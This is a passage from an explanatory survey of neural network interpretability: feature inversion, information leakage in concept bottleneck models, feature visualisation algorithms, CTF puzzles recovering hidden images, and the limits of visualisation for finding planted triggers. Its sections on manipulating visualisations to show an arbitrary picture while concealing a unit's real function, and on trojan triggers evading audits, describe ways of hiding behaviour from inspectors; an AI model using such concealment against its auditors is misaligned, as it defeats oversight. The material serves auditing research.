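A decoder can also add details that are missing from its input. Dosovitskiy and Brox trained one on HOG, an older hand-designed description of images, which they computed from greyscale pictures. It coloured grass and sky correctly because it had learned what colour they usually are. To test whether AlexNet's last layer contained colour information, they recoloured a photograph of a red apple green and blue. The decoder for that layer recovered the colours, which it could not have guessed from the shape. It relied mostly on the small scores of the less likely classes and little on the five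 highest scores. Sharing a classifier's full list of scores may therefore reveal much more about a photograph than sharing only its label.

For the first fully connected layer, the decoder produced almost the same picture using only whether each of the 4,096 units was active, without the sizes of the activations. This information fits in 512 bytes, and the decoder supplied the rest from what it had learned about natural images.

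### Newer results on what survives

Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, measured where nine convolutional networks lose information. For each layer, they fitted a linear decoder that takes the layer's output at one position and reconstructs the patch of the layer's input that produced it. They scored each layer by the share of the patch's variance that the decoder recovers. In seven of the nine networks, the first layer scored about 1.0, but the last layer with filters larger than 1×1 scored only 0.1 to 0.4. Each score covers a single layer, so it doesn't measure how much of the original photograph survives, and a stronger decoder could recover more.

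Compression predicted the loss more consistently than depth. VGG16's first layer turns each patch of 27 numbers into 64, so it needs to lose little information, while its last layer turns 4,608 numbers into 512. Patches often vary in fewer ways than their size suggests, so Spiridonov and colleagues counted the independent directions that account for 98% of the variation and divided that count by the number of output channels. This ratio explained why four ResNet-50 layers of identical shape scored 0.52, 0.85, 0.52 and 0.38.

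Training also affects how much of the input a network preserves. In 10 of 13 networks, trained filters preserved slightly less of their input on average than random ones. *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues, 2025) compared SigLIP and SigLIP2, two transformer models with the same design. SigLIP learned only to match images with text, while SigLIP2 also learned tasks such as writing captions and filling in hidden parts of images. Decoders produced noticeably better reconstructions from SigLIP2's features.

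Early and middle layers are redundant enough that inversion can work from damaged activations. In *Readout Representation*, Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025) added noise to activations from VGG19, a close relative of VGG16, until their correlation with the originals fell to about 0.3. From the lower layers, they could still recover images whose pixels correlated above 0.9 with the original photographs. Deep layers tolerated much less noise. When the input itself was random noise, the method tolerated no disturbance to the activations in any layer. Encrypted data also looks like noise, so attempts to recover it from activations may be just as fragile.

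Recent attacks use image generators to fill in missing detail. According to *DecoyFace* (2026), these attacks can recover identifiable faces from the intermediate activations a phone sends to a server after running the first layers of a face-recognition network. *Pseudo-Invertible Neural Networks* (2026) reconstructs faces from even less information, a classifier's 40 scores for facial attributes such as high cheekbones. The reconstructed faces agreed with the originals on 92.3% of the attributes. But many people share the same attributes, so a sharp, plausible face made this way may not look like the person in the photograph.

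Some newer methods use the original image again. Shu (2026), in *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, reports a similarity score of 0.417 for reconstructions from the deepest features of ResNet-50, where 1 means identical. On the same test, Mahendran and Vedaldi's search scored 0.075 and a trained decoder 0.159. Shu also found that reconstructions from single deep channels show the whole scene. However, the method sends activations backwards through derivatives calculated at the original image, which, like the deconvnet's switches, supply information about the image that the activations may lack. *From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion* (2026) explicitly uses the original image too, tracing a feature back through the network's computation on that image. Such methods can explain a network's response to a known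 image, but they can't recover an unknown one from its activations alone.

### Extra information in layers meant for named concepts

Activations can carry hidden information even if nobody planted it. In a concept bottleneck model, one layer has a unit for each concept on a fixed list, and the final classifier receives only those units' outputs. A model that identifies bird species might have a unit for "spotted wing". This design is meant to let a person read the concept values and understand why the model chose a species.

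An experiment with CUB, a collection of more than 10,000 photographs of 200 bird species, tested whether the units stick to their concepts. Human annotators had labelled the photographs for 109 visible features. The experimenter took a network pretrained on ImageNet and trained versions of it in two ways. In sequential training, the network first learns the concepts, and a separate classifier then learns to name the species from the concept values without changing them. In joint training, both parts learn at once by minimising

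a × (concept error) + (species error)

where a sets the importance of the concepts. The species error can then change the concept units too.

The joint models identified about 70% of species correctly in new photographs, against about 40% for the sequential ones. When human labels replaced the models' own concept values, accuracy fell to about 15% for the joint models and 30% for the sequential ones. The joint classifiers relied on information in the concept values beyond the concepts themselves.

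The hidden code was also much the same across runs. The classifier from one joint model could use concept values from another trained separately, with almost no loss of accuracy. The shared code seems to depend on the pretrained network, because models trained from scratch did not develop one. However, those models were much less accurate, so the comparison is weak. Changing a also made the codes less compatible. The extra information tended to collect in concepts that were nearly always absent or nearly always present, whose labels give little information about a particular bird.

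The code left statistical traces that let a small classifier tell, with 82% accuracy, which of two joint models with the same settings had produced a set of concept values. Accuracy rose to 98% when both models used dropout, which randomly switches off units during training.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) traces the problem to the training objective, which requires each unit to predict its concept but doesn't stop it from encoding anything else. Continuous values leave plenty of room. If 0.91 and 0.97 both mean "spotted wing", the difference between them can convey something about the species. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines this kind of leakage as

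I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

where C is the true concept, Ĉ the unit's value, Y the species and I the mutual information, meaning how much one quantity reveals about the other.

Leakage is easy to miss because it does not lower accuracy. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a unit for "young" that encodes the name of a basketball team, which helps the model classify people as male. One test is to give the classifier only concepts known to be irrelevant to the task. If it still classifies accurately, those units must also encode other information.

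More elaborate designs don't necessarily help. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) found about twice as much label leakage in two of them, CEM and ProbCBM, as in the standard model, though from one training run each. Rounding every concept value to yes or no removes the extra information in the decimal places, but a unit can still leak information if its errors depend on the species.

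## Synthesising the image that most excites a unit

Feature visualisation, also called activation maximisation, needs only the network and a chosen unit to excite, whereas feature inversion starts from recorded activations. The resulting image can show a pattern that doesn't appear in any single layer's weights.

### The algorithm

The tutorial *CNN feature visualization in 50 lines of code* gives a bare version for VGG19 that runs in about a minute on a laptop:

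1. Choose a unit and fill an image with random pixel values.
2. Run the image through the network as far as the unit's layer, and average the unit's feature map into one number, f(x).
3. Calculate the gradient of f with respect to the pixels, meaning the rate at which f rises as each pixel gets brighter.
4. Divide the gradient by its standard deviation, multiply it by a small step size and add it to the image.
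5. Clip any pixel that has left the permitted range, and go back to step 2.

Most versions also include a regulariser, R(x), as feature inversion does. The aim is then to find

x* = argmax f(x) − R(x)

where argmax means the image x that gives the largest value. The search climbs from wherever it starts and can stop at a local peak, so different starting images can give different results.

A small example shows what the gradient contains. Leaving out biases, suppose the chosen unit adds up the outputs of several first-layer units:

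f(x) = Σ vⱼ ReLU(wⱼ · x)

Each wⱼ holds the weights of one first-layer unit and has the same shape as the image, so it can be viewed as a picture. vⱼ is the weight on that unit's output. The gradient is the sum of vⱼwⱼ over the units that are active on x. The Neurovision network had only one such picture, so every step added the same text. Here each step adds a mixture of pictures, which changes as units switch on and off. In a deeper network, the gradient combines weights from every layer below the chosen unit, so a dog's face can appear even if no layer's weights look like one.

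Following the gradient also avoids the cancellation that affects expanded weights. For the unit that computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the expanded weight is zero. But the gradient is 1 when x is positive and −1 when x is negative, so a search finds the bright pattern if it starts at a positive x and the dark pattern if it starts at a negative x.

The target can be a single neuron, a whole channel, a layer or one of the classifier's outputs. For outputs, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, got better images by maximising a class's logit than its probability. Logits are the raw scores that the softmax function converts into probabilities. One possible reason is that the search can raise a probability just by lowering the scores of the other classes. The probability's gradient can also vanish, because the derivative of a probability p with respect to its own logit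 is p(1 − p), which is about one millionth when p is one millionth.

*Neuralflag* (Green, 2019) describes a puzzle network that accepted one secret 11×50 image. The network gave random images almost no chance of being the secret image, so the gradient was close to zero. Green replaced the softmax with a linear output, and gradient ascent on the 550 pixels then produced the picture given as the solution. The network had three fully connected layers and was trained on only one positive example, so it had probably memorised that image.

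### Why the plain version produces noise

On ordinary classifiers, the plain algorithm mostly produces what Olah and colleagues call "nonsensical high-frequency patterns", in which brightness changes sharply from pixel to pixel. The network responds strongly to these patterns, but people can't interpret them. They resemble adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a network give the wrong answer.

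Olah and colleagues don't fully understand the cause, but they think that strides and pooling play an important part. The grid below shows how many positions of a 3×3 filter cover each pixel when the stride is 2, away from the image's edges:

```
4 2 4 2
2 1 2 1
4 2 4 2
2 1 2 1
```

If every weight is 1 and every output counts equally, these numbers are also the gradient. Each step then changes some pixels four times as much as others, although the filter is uniform. Max pooling makes the gradient more uneven because it passes the gradient to only one position in each block.

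### Making the images readable

Much of the work on this method has tried to remove this noise. Erhan and colleagues introduced the method in 2009 with very little regularisation, and Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman applied it to convolutional classifiers in 2013. Others then added smoothness penalties, random shifts and image generators. In 2017, Olah and colleagues combined several of these techniques into a procedure that is still in use. *Probing the Probes* (2025), for example, uses it because optimising without it often produces high-frequency artefacts.

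A common choice for the penalty R(x) is total variation, which Mahendran and Vedaldi used for inversion. It penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, so it is zero for a flat image and very large for a checkerboard. Blurring the image at each step has a similar effect. Both methods also suppress real edges. A bilateral filter reduces this problem because it blurs less across edges. *SALVE* (2025) combines total variation with random transformations and a penalty on large pixel values.

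**Random transformations.** The search can randomly shift, scale and rotate the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that still excite the unit after these changes build up. Olah and colleagues shift the image by up to 16 pixels, scale it by up to 5%, rotate it by up to 5 degrees and shift it again by up to 8 pixels, at each of 2,560 steps. Averaged over the four possible alignments, every pixel has the same gradient, (4 + 2 + 2 + 1)/4 = 2.25, so shifting removes the checkerboard described above.

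**Fourier parameterisation.** Any image is a sum of waves of brightness, some coarse and some fine. The Fourier transform, F, gives each wave's magnitude, or contrast, and its phase, or position. The search can adjust a list of waves z instead of the pixels:

x = F⁻¹(w ⊙ z)

Here w multiplies each wave by a factor that is larger for coarse waves, and F⁻¹ turns the waves back into pixels. A step of a given size now changes coarse structure more than fine detail. The search can still reach the same images. Olah and colleagues couldn't tell whether the change only speeds up the search or also leads it to different peaks.

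**Magnitude constraint.** The Fourier method still gave images with too much fine detail on newer networks. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, therefore fixed the magnitudes and searched only over the phases:

x = F⁻¹(r e^(iφ))

The magnitudes r are averages over natural photographs, and φ contains the phases, which matter more than magnitudes when people recognise objects. MACO needs only two random transformations, cropping and added noise. As a test, six other classifiers labelled the images. One of them, VGG16, recognised the intended class in 90% of the MACO images made from a ResNetV2 network, against 20% for the Fourier method.

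More natural images can excite the unit less. On another network, removing MACO's cropping and noise raised the average logit from about 5 to 11.7, but the images looked less like photographs by both of the study's measures. MACO's constraint on frequencies could also distort hidden content. White text on a black background has a different mix of frequencies from an average photograph, so MACO can't reproduce it exactly. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that showing a spurious feature may require an image with an unnatural spectrum.

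**Generative priors.** Another option is to search only among the images that a trained image generator can produce. This gives the most realistic pictures, but it is hard to tell which details come from the generator and which from the network under study. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to draw samples from

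q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(β s(x))

where p(x) is the probability of a natural image, s(x) the activation and β the weight on the activation. When β is zero, the samples are ordinary natural images. The most probable image under q is also the solution to the earlier objective with R(x) = −log p(x)/β. Zhou and colleagues show that, among all distributions with the same average activation, this one stays closest to natural images. But if p gives an image zero probability, the method can't produce it, however strongly it excites the unit. An artificial trigger may be such an image.

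**Matching real activations.** *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) searches for an image whose activations in earlier layers have the same distribution as those of reference photographs, instead of maximising the unit's activation. CLIP, a separate model, identified the intended class in 66.6% of the images made this way from ResNet-50, compared with 12.9% for MACO and 6.7% for the Fourier method. On real photographs, CLIP's accuracy was 69.1%. The reference photographs for an inner unit are those that excite it most, so this method can't be expected to reveal a trigger that none of them contains.

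### Content that the search misses

Feature visualisation can't reveal anything that doesn't affect the chosen unit's response. If two sets of weights give the same response f(x) for every image, they also give the same optimal image x*. Data hidden in the least significant bits of the weights leaves the picture practically unchanged, and weights in later layers don't affect it at all.

The search can miss content that affects the unit. If the unit's ReLU outputs zero on the starting image, the gradient is also zero and the search makes no progress. A trigger detector may well behave this way. The investigator can instead maximise the value before the ReLU or start from many different images, but units in earlier layers that output zero can still block the search.

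A search may also show only one of several things that excite a unit. Olah and colleagues got an image that suggested a detector for the tops of dogs' heads. They then generated several images at once, with an extra term that rewarded differences between them. Some of these had no eyes, and the unit turned out to respond mainly to fur texture. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and cars. Similarly, a single search might show a unit's ordinary feature and miss a planted one, even if nobody has altered the network to produce misleading visualisations.

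### Flagsifier

Flagsifier, a puzzle from the 2018 DEF CON qualifier, shows how much the choice of search can matter. Contestants received a convolutional classifier and some sample images, each a row of 38 handwritten capital letters. The network took an input of 1,064×28 pixels and had 40 output classes. The puzzle's name suggested that the network had learned to recognise an image of the flag.

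In *Winning the DEF CON Quals CTF! Writeups*, Hume considered optimising the pixels in the style of Deep Dream, a relative of feature visualisation, but the result might be unreadable. Hume chose instead to build images from real handwritten letters and change the letters one at a time. This would give readable text, though the search might get stuck if the network responded only when every letter was right. The letters came from EMNIST, a public collection of handwritten characters that the puzzle's maker had also used.

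The network gave each sample a score of 1.0 for one class and 0.0 for the rest, which hid partial matches. Hume opened the model file in a hex editor, which shows a file's raw bytes, and changed "softmax" to "linear", adding a space to keep the length the same. The outputs then varied. All flags in the contest began with OOO, and an image with those letters followed by blank space gave the highest score for class 2 (counting from zero).

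The first search went from left to right, trying each letter in a random handwriting, and gave garbage. Averaging 20 handwritten samples of each letter recovered the opening OOO, but the rest looked random. Hume then tried 30 samples of every letter at each position and ran the search again from its own result, so that each choice took the other letters into account. This gave

OOOSOMGAUTHKNTICIWTTILIGCWCCISRTQUIVCT

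Of these 38 letters, 26 are correct. Hume could make out "some authentic intelligence is", and a teammate guessed that the last word was "required". The work took four hours.

Another team tried gradient ascent on the pixels. According to BFS's *DEF CON CTF Qualifier 2018* (2018), this produced no readable picture until the team forced all 38 letters to be the same, and then it worked only for the 26 classes that stood for a single repeated letter. The team switched to simulated annealing, which swaps letters at random, keeps the swaps that raise the score and sometimes keeps one that lowers it to avoid getting stuck. For class 2, this recovered the words "intelligence is required".

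Class 1 was a decoy whose text included the words "message to waste your time". The solvers in CTFtime's *Flagsifier* submitted several versions of that text before moving on to the right class. Their search picked the best letter for each position in turn, and they averaged and corrected several noisy results by hand.

The letters probably helped because they kept the search among images like those the network had seen in training. An unrestricted search can set all 29,792 pixels freely, and most images it could produce look nothing like text. But the shapes of the letters came from the solvers' own samples, and only their order came from the network. Someone who didn't know that the secret was text could not have searched this way. The search also relied on partly correct strings scoring higher than random ones, and a network can be built so that they don't.

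### How well people understand the images

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether synthesised images help people predict what a unit responds to. Participants saw nine images that strongly excited a channel of InceptionV1 and nine that had the opposite effect, then chose which of two new photographs would excite it more. In the first experiment, ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time with images made by Olah and colleagues' method and 92% of the time with natural photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs.

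A second experiment, with 23 participants, confirmed the result and found no significant difference between experts and lay people. Participants guided by only one strongly activating image were 73% accurate when it was a photograph and about 65% accurate when it was synthesised. The new photographs always came from the extremes of the channel's range, which made the task easier than predicting the channel's response to typical images.

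The result concerns ordinary photographs, but a search for hidden content may involve patterns that no available photograph contains, which natural examples therefore can't show.

Newer methods have done better than the 2017 method. In a study with 174 participants, Fel and colleagues hid different parts of the same photograph and asked which version would excite an output unit more. Images from their method, MACO, helped participants significantly more than images from the 2017 method, which were not significantly better than no images. Görgün and colleagues asked 58 people to describe synthesised images in their own words. Descriptions of images from Görgün and colleagues' own method were much closer to the true class names than descriptions of MACO images.

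When people are tested by choosing between two photographs, they can succeed by ruling out the wrong one, which weakens the test. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of each unit's activation range, which carry almost no information about what excites it. Participants still scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 and 53.6% on a vision transformer. Ruling out the wrong photograph could also have inflated the scores of Borowski and colleagues, but example photographs still helped their participants more than synthesised images did in trials without weakly activating examples, where the wrong choice was harder to rule out.

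Colin and colleagues then used two new tasks to compare six vision transformers. Because single units often respond to several unrelated things, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a layer's activations into more specific features. For each feature, participants saw a MACO image, nine strongly activating photographs and heatmaps showing where the feature was active. They then either clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph or described the feature in words. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

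| Model | Location score (chance = 50) | Fit of description to images (chance = 0.19) | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, supervised | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B, supervised | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

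The two supervised models learned from labelled photographs. The other four are foundation models, trained on large collections of images for use in many tasks. All four scored below ViT-B, the supervised model of the same size, on the first three measures. Participants were most confident about DINOv2, although it had the lowest location score and the least agreement. Confidence is therefore a poor sign that someone has interpreted a feature correctly.

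Features that were active in small areas were easier to understand. The correlation between this property and the location score was 0.91, though across only six models. Accuracy on standard vision tasks did not predict how understandable a model was. Participants saw all three kinds of evidence together, so the study doesn't show how much the synthesised images contributed.

### A check against known brain regions

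For most units, nobody knows in advance what the synthesised image should look like. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, found a case where the answer is partly known. TRIBE v2 predicts the brain activity that a video would cause, as measured by a brain scanner, and neuroscientists already know what many visual regions respond to. For each of seven regions, they searched for a still greyscale image that maximised

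(mean activity in the region) − (mean activity elsewhere)

with a mild penalty on the strength of the image's waves. The second term excludes images that simply excite the whole brain. They used a Fourier parameterisation and no image generator, so any recognisable shape had to come from the model.

Most of the results matched expectations. Images for the early visual regions, V1 to V4, progressed from small edges to larger curves. The face region's images contained eyes, noses and mouths. The motion region's images contained streaks like those in a long-exposure photograph, even though the search could produce only still images. The place region's images were less clear, with parallel lines that didn't look like scenes or buildings. The images for V2 and V3 each excited a neighbouring region more than the target region.

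The best synthesised face image gave a predicted activity of 0.339 in the face region, about four times the 0.080 predicted for a photograph of a real face. An image that excites a unit far more than any photograph may therefore exaggerate the feature or include patterns that mean nothing to a person. When Bladon and Bent allowed colour, the predicted activity hardly changed, but a fine texture appeared over the face.

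The test covers only the model's predictions, because nobody showed the images to people in a scanner. Bladon and Bent themselves judged the images, knowing what each region should prefer. The image with the highest predicted activity was not always the most face-like, so they recommend running the search several times and choosing by eye. They did this in their main figure, replacing one of the five face images with the clearest face they had produced.

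## How far a synthesised image can be trusted

Unlike Bladon and Bent, an investigator rarely has the correct answer for a unit, and so may be tempted to treat the synthesised image as the answer.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, call a visualisation method unreliable if someone can change a unit's picture without changing the unit's behaviour on relevant test data. For a classifier of photographs, the relevant data are photographs, so a change in how the unit responds to random noise doesn't count. Their formal version describes the reverse mismatch. If m(u) is the picture that the method gives for unit u, the method is unreliable when two units u and v exist such that

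m(u) = m(v), but u and v behave differently

Either mismatch means that nobody can safely infer a unit's behaviour from its picture.

Geirhos and colleagues showed that editing a network can make its synthesised images show an arbitrary picture, such as the Mona Lisa, while its ImageNet accuracy falls only from 69.146% to 68.744%. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues later found that this is possible without changing the architecture, and proposed a defence (*Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, 2024).

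A visualisation can contain a planted picture, so a portrait or a line of text that emerges from random noise is a genuine discovery of hidden content. But the picture may be unrelated to what the unit does. The unit that displays the Mona Lisa may be an ordinary bird detector, and a unit with an innocent picture may respond to something its maker wants to conceal. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that an auditor who did not train the network can't rely on the method.

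### Comparing the paths of real and synthesised images

Most developers have no reason to deceive anyone, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unmodified InceptionV1. They reasoned that if a synthesised image explains how a network processes photographs, the network should process that image in much the same way. For example, two photographs of cats both contain paws, so they should activate some of the same units before the "cat" output, and a good synthesised cat should activate those units too. They chose units in the output layer because each is known to recognise one class.

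For each layer, they took the activations caused by two images and calculated Spearman's rank correlation. This ranks the layer's activations from lowest to highest for each image and measures how well the two rankings agree. They then placed the result on a scale between two baselines:

score = (v − d) / (s − d)

Here s is the average correlation between photographs of the same class, d the average between photographs of different classes, and v the average between photographs of a class and visualisations for that class. If s were 0.5, d 0.3 and v 0.32, the score would be 0.1. A score of 1 means a synthesised cat resembles real cats as much as they resemble one another, and 0 means it resembles them no more than photographs of other classes do.

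The comparison covered 138 layers and sub-layers, the largest with 802,816 values. Comparing every pair of validation photographs from different classes would have taken about 1,800 years, so Geirhos and colleagues sampled pairs from ten random classes and made ten visualisations for each class. They left out photographs that the network misclassified.

The score stayed close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same pattern. The unusual colours and textures of synthesised images could explain a difference in the earliest layers, but the scores are still low in layers that respond to parts of objects, which a synthesised cat ought to share with a real one. The rise near the end is weak evidence that the network processes both kinds of image in the same way. The search optimises the "cat" output directly,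 so the layers just before it have to respond somewhat as they would to a real cat, however the earlier layers process the image.

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether any unfamiliar image would fail this test by recalculating the baselines with two other collections of photographs. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet, but standard networks lose roughly 10 to 15% in accuracy on it. NINCO contains only objects from outside ImageNet's classes. In all but the last few layers, photographs of the same class from these collections still activated the network more similarly to each other than visualisations did to ImageNet photographs. Ordinary unfamiliarity therefore doesn't explain the result, though visualisations may be much further from ImageNet than NINCO is.

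The correlation compares activations position by position, so a synthesised image also scores lower if it has the right features in the wrong places. Real cats appear in different places too, which lowers the upper baseline, but visualisations often repeat a feature all over the image. The test covers only one network and one visualisation method, the 2017 procedure, and doesn't show how visualisations of inner units would score.

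### Other signs of a separate route

Görgün and colleagues similarly had ResNet-50 classify images synthesised for its own output units. It predicted the intended class for only 21.3% of the Fourier images and 29.4% of the MACO images, although the search had maximised that class's logit. The corresponding figures were 60.1% and 66.1% for ConvNeXt, and 15.5% and 9.2% for DenseNet-121. Raising one logit doesn't stop others from rising, and irrelevant features in the image can raise another class's logit above the intended one.

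According to Borowski and colleagues, synthesised images also excite units about ten times as much as photographs do. Stopping the search once the activation matches that of a photograph doesn't solve this problem, because the resulting images had little colour contrast and hardly resembled meaningful features.

*Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026) reports a similar split in image encoders, networks that turn images into lists of numbers for comparison. A white canvas with a few optimised marks can score as highly similar to a target object. When a real photograph of the object was blended in, the similarity often dropped sharply before recovering. If the marks were a faint version of the object, the photograph should have strengthened the match, so the drop suggests that the encoder can arrive at the same result in two separate ways.

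A search can stay closer to the natural route if it starts from a photograph. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) maximises

f(x) − λ‖Φ(x) − Φ(x₀)‖

where x₀ is the photograph, Φ gives the activations of a chosen layer and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With a moderate λ, the resulting images passed the layer-by-layer check. They even resembled photographs of the class more closely than those photographs resembled one another. This is partly built in, because the penalty rewards natural activations directly. When people had to predict which of two photographs would excite a unit, they were right 58.4% of the time with these images, 55.9% with strongly activating photographs and 50.3% with no help.

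The method can also mislead. Maximising the "school bus" output from a photograph of an iguana adds bus-like features to it, even though the original inhibited that output. *Feature Accentuation* therefore recommends masking the result with a map of the regions that mattered in the original. It also warns that a realistic image doesn't guarantee a good explanation.

A synthesised image can pass the check and still be misleading. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that detects grass in a network whose training photographs of cows all show grass. A realistic image of a cow in a field would pass, but it would wrongly suggest that the unit detects cows.

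### What a maximum reveals about a function

Better search methods can't remove every problem, because even a perfect visualisation contains limited information. Geirhos and colleagues consider a unit whose response f(x) lies between 0 and 1, for images with pixel values in the same range. They suppose that an investigator has the images that excite the unit most and least, knows the unit's response to both, and can use any procedure to predict its response to a new image.

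Guessing the midpoint between the highest and lowest responses never misses by more than half the distance between them, (f_max − f_min)/2. Geirhos and colleagues proved that, for many kinds of function, no use of the visualisation can guarantee a smaller error. A pair of units that look at a single pixel of brightness x shows why:

```
x                    0    0.25   0.5   0.75   1

ReLU(2x - 1)         0    0      0     0.5    1
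1 - ReLU(1 - 2x)     0    0.5    1     1      1
```

Both units respond least to a black pixel and most to a white one, with the same values, 0 and 1, so their visualisations can be identical. But at x = 0.5 one gives 0 and the other gives 1, so any single prediction is off by at least 0.5 for one of them. The investigator can't tell from the images whether the response will be nearer the maximum or the minimum. Each function has a flat stretch, so its highest or lowest point isn't unique, but giving that stretch a very slight slope would make it unique and hardly change the other values.

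Each of these functions is a tiny neural network with one ReLU. Knowing that a unit belongs to a neural network therefore doesn't help. Nor does knowing that its response never falls as the pixel gets brighter, since that is true of both. The theorems give the following answers for different kinds of prior knowledge:

| What the investigator knows about the unit | Can they predict its response to a new image? | Can they tell whether it is nearer the maximum or minimum? |
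|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network, even one trained to minimise its expected error | No | No |
| It consists of linear pieces (piecewise affine) | No | No |
| It only rises or only falls as pixels get brighter (monotonic) | No | No |
| It is convex, so its graph never rises above a straight line between two of its points | No | No |
| Its slope has a known limit (Lipschitz) | No | Only if the limit is small |
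| It is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant (affine) | No | No |
| It is affine with a single input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

"No" means that no method can guarantee success for every function of that kind, though partial gains are possible in some cases. For convex functions, Geirhos and colleagues prove an error bound of a quarter of the range instead of half. A limit on the slope helps because it rules out sudden changes. The pair above needs a slope of 2, so a known limit below 2 would exclude both functions.

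The result for weighted sums is surprising because these are the simplest units in a network. Suppose an image has two pixels. One unit outputs the brightness of the left pixel, x₁, and another outputs the darkness of the right pixel, 1 − x₂. An image with a bright left pixel and a dark right one maximises both units, and the reverse minimises both. But if both pixels are bright, the first unit outputs 1 and the second outputs 0.

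This failure comes from the limits on pixel values. The search pushes each pixel to black or white, which reveals the sign of its weight but not the size. Geirhos and colleagues note that regularisation can restore the missing information for weighted sums. Fixing the sum of squared pixel values, for example, would do this. The text in Neurovision would be readable with or without this constraint, because its weights differed only in sign.

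The theorems prove that almost every function has a misleading counterpart, but not that training is likely to produce it. They also cover errors on any possible image, including noise, whereas an investigator may care only about photographs. Geirhos and colleagues reply that their counterexamples are simple functions of a kind that training could easily find, but they leave open how often it does.

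This is also why the theorems don't contradict Borowski and colleagues, whose participants did much better than chance with synthesised images. People's assumptions may suit many of the units that training produces, but nobody can tell in advance which ones. Geirhos and colleagues looked for a way to predict this, using data on how well people understood 84 units of InceptionV1. People did better with units whose gradient changed direction less in the first steps of the search (a correlation of −0.36 between the angle and their score). A second measure of linearity, covering the whole search, showed no relationship with their scores.

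### Visualisation as a source of hypotheses

Defenders of the method never proposed using it alone. *Feature Visualization* warned in 2017 that it would not give a satisfactory understanding without other tools. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues list seven kinds of evidence that certain InceptionV1 units detect curves, and a synthesised image is only the first. In their view, the image shows what causes a unit to fire, because the search added everything in it for that purpose. Photographs show how the unit behaves in practice and whether it also responds to something else.

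In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) found no evidence that a widely used feature visualisation method helped people understand what causes a unit's activation better than simple alternatives did. A synthesised image may contain the cause, but the viewer still has to pick it out from everything else in the picture.

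In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata and colleagues tested one such unit in detail. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the unit's activations. The strongest activations came from images with curves in the expected direction, but strong activations were rare, and the unit fired in only 11% of cases. Clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of its activity when weighted by the strength of the response. Some of the rest came from faint curves that Cammarata had missed.

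They also changed the input and measured the effect. As they rotated a photograph of a curve, the unit gradually stopped firing and a unit for the next orientation took over. Simple drawings of curves raised its activation by up to 24 standard deviations above the average. But tiny changes to a drawing could shift the activation by several standard deviations, so the unit is less dependable than it seems from its picture. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set the weights of an artificial network by hand according to their explanation. Its units responded to drawn curves in roughly the same way as the originals.

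This evidence is compatible with the failed sanity check, because the check covered visualisations of output units and the curve detectors are inner units. The conclusion about curves also rests on tests that could have refuted it, which a picture alone could not have done.

Olah and colleagues acknowledge that their seven arguments don't rule out a unit also responding to a rare second stimulus. This is a serious gap when searching for trojans, because a trigger is meant to be rare. Geirhos and colleagues also caution that someone can manipulate which photographs excite a unit most. A more direct test is to intervene, for instance by pasting a suspected trigger into ordinary photographs and counting how many of the network's labels change.

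### What the results leave standing

Geirhos and colleagues recommend visualisation for exploration but not for confirmation. Their criticism leaves several uses unaffected. Running the network once on a synthesised image is enough to confirm that it excites a unit. If readable text appears in a search that used no image generator or reference photographs, the network's parameters are the likely source. Repeating the search on an unrelated network can show whether the search settings produced the text instead. In puzzles such as Neuralflag, the goal was to recover the stored picture, so it didn't matter whether the network processed it the way it processes photographs.

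An image that fails the sanity check may still be a trigger. The check measures how closely the network's processing of the image resembles its processing of ordinary photographs, and the network may process an artificial trigger differently. An unremarkable visualisation is much weaker evidence, since neither the unit's maximum nor a handful of photographs can rule out that the unit responds to some other pattern.

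## Recovering a secret labelling rule or trigger from a trained classifier

In 2023, Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, trained a small convolutional network on a secret labelling rule and challenged others to work out the rule from the network. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn succeeded, partly through feature visualisation. Casper could check their answer because he had written the rule.

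### The rule behind a digit classifier

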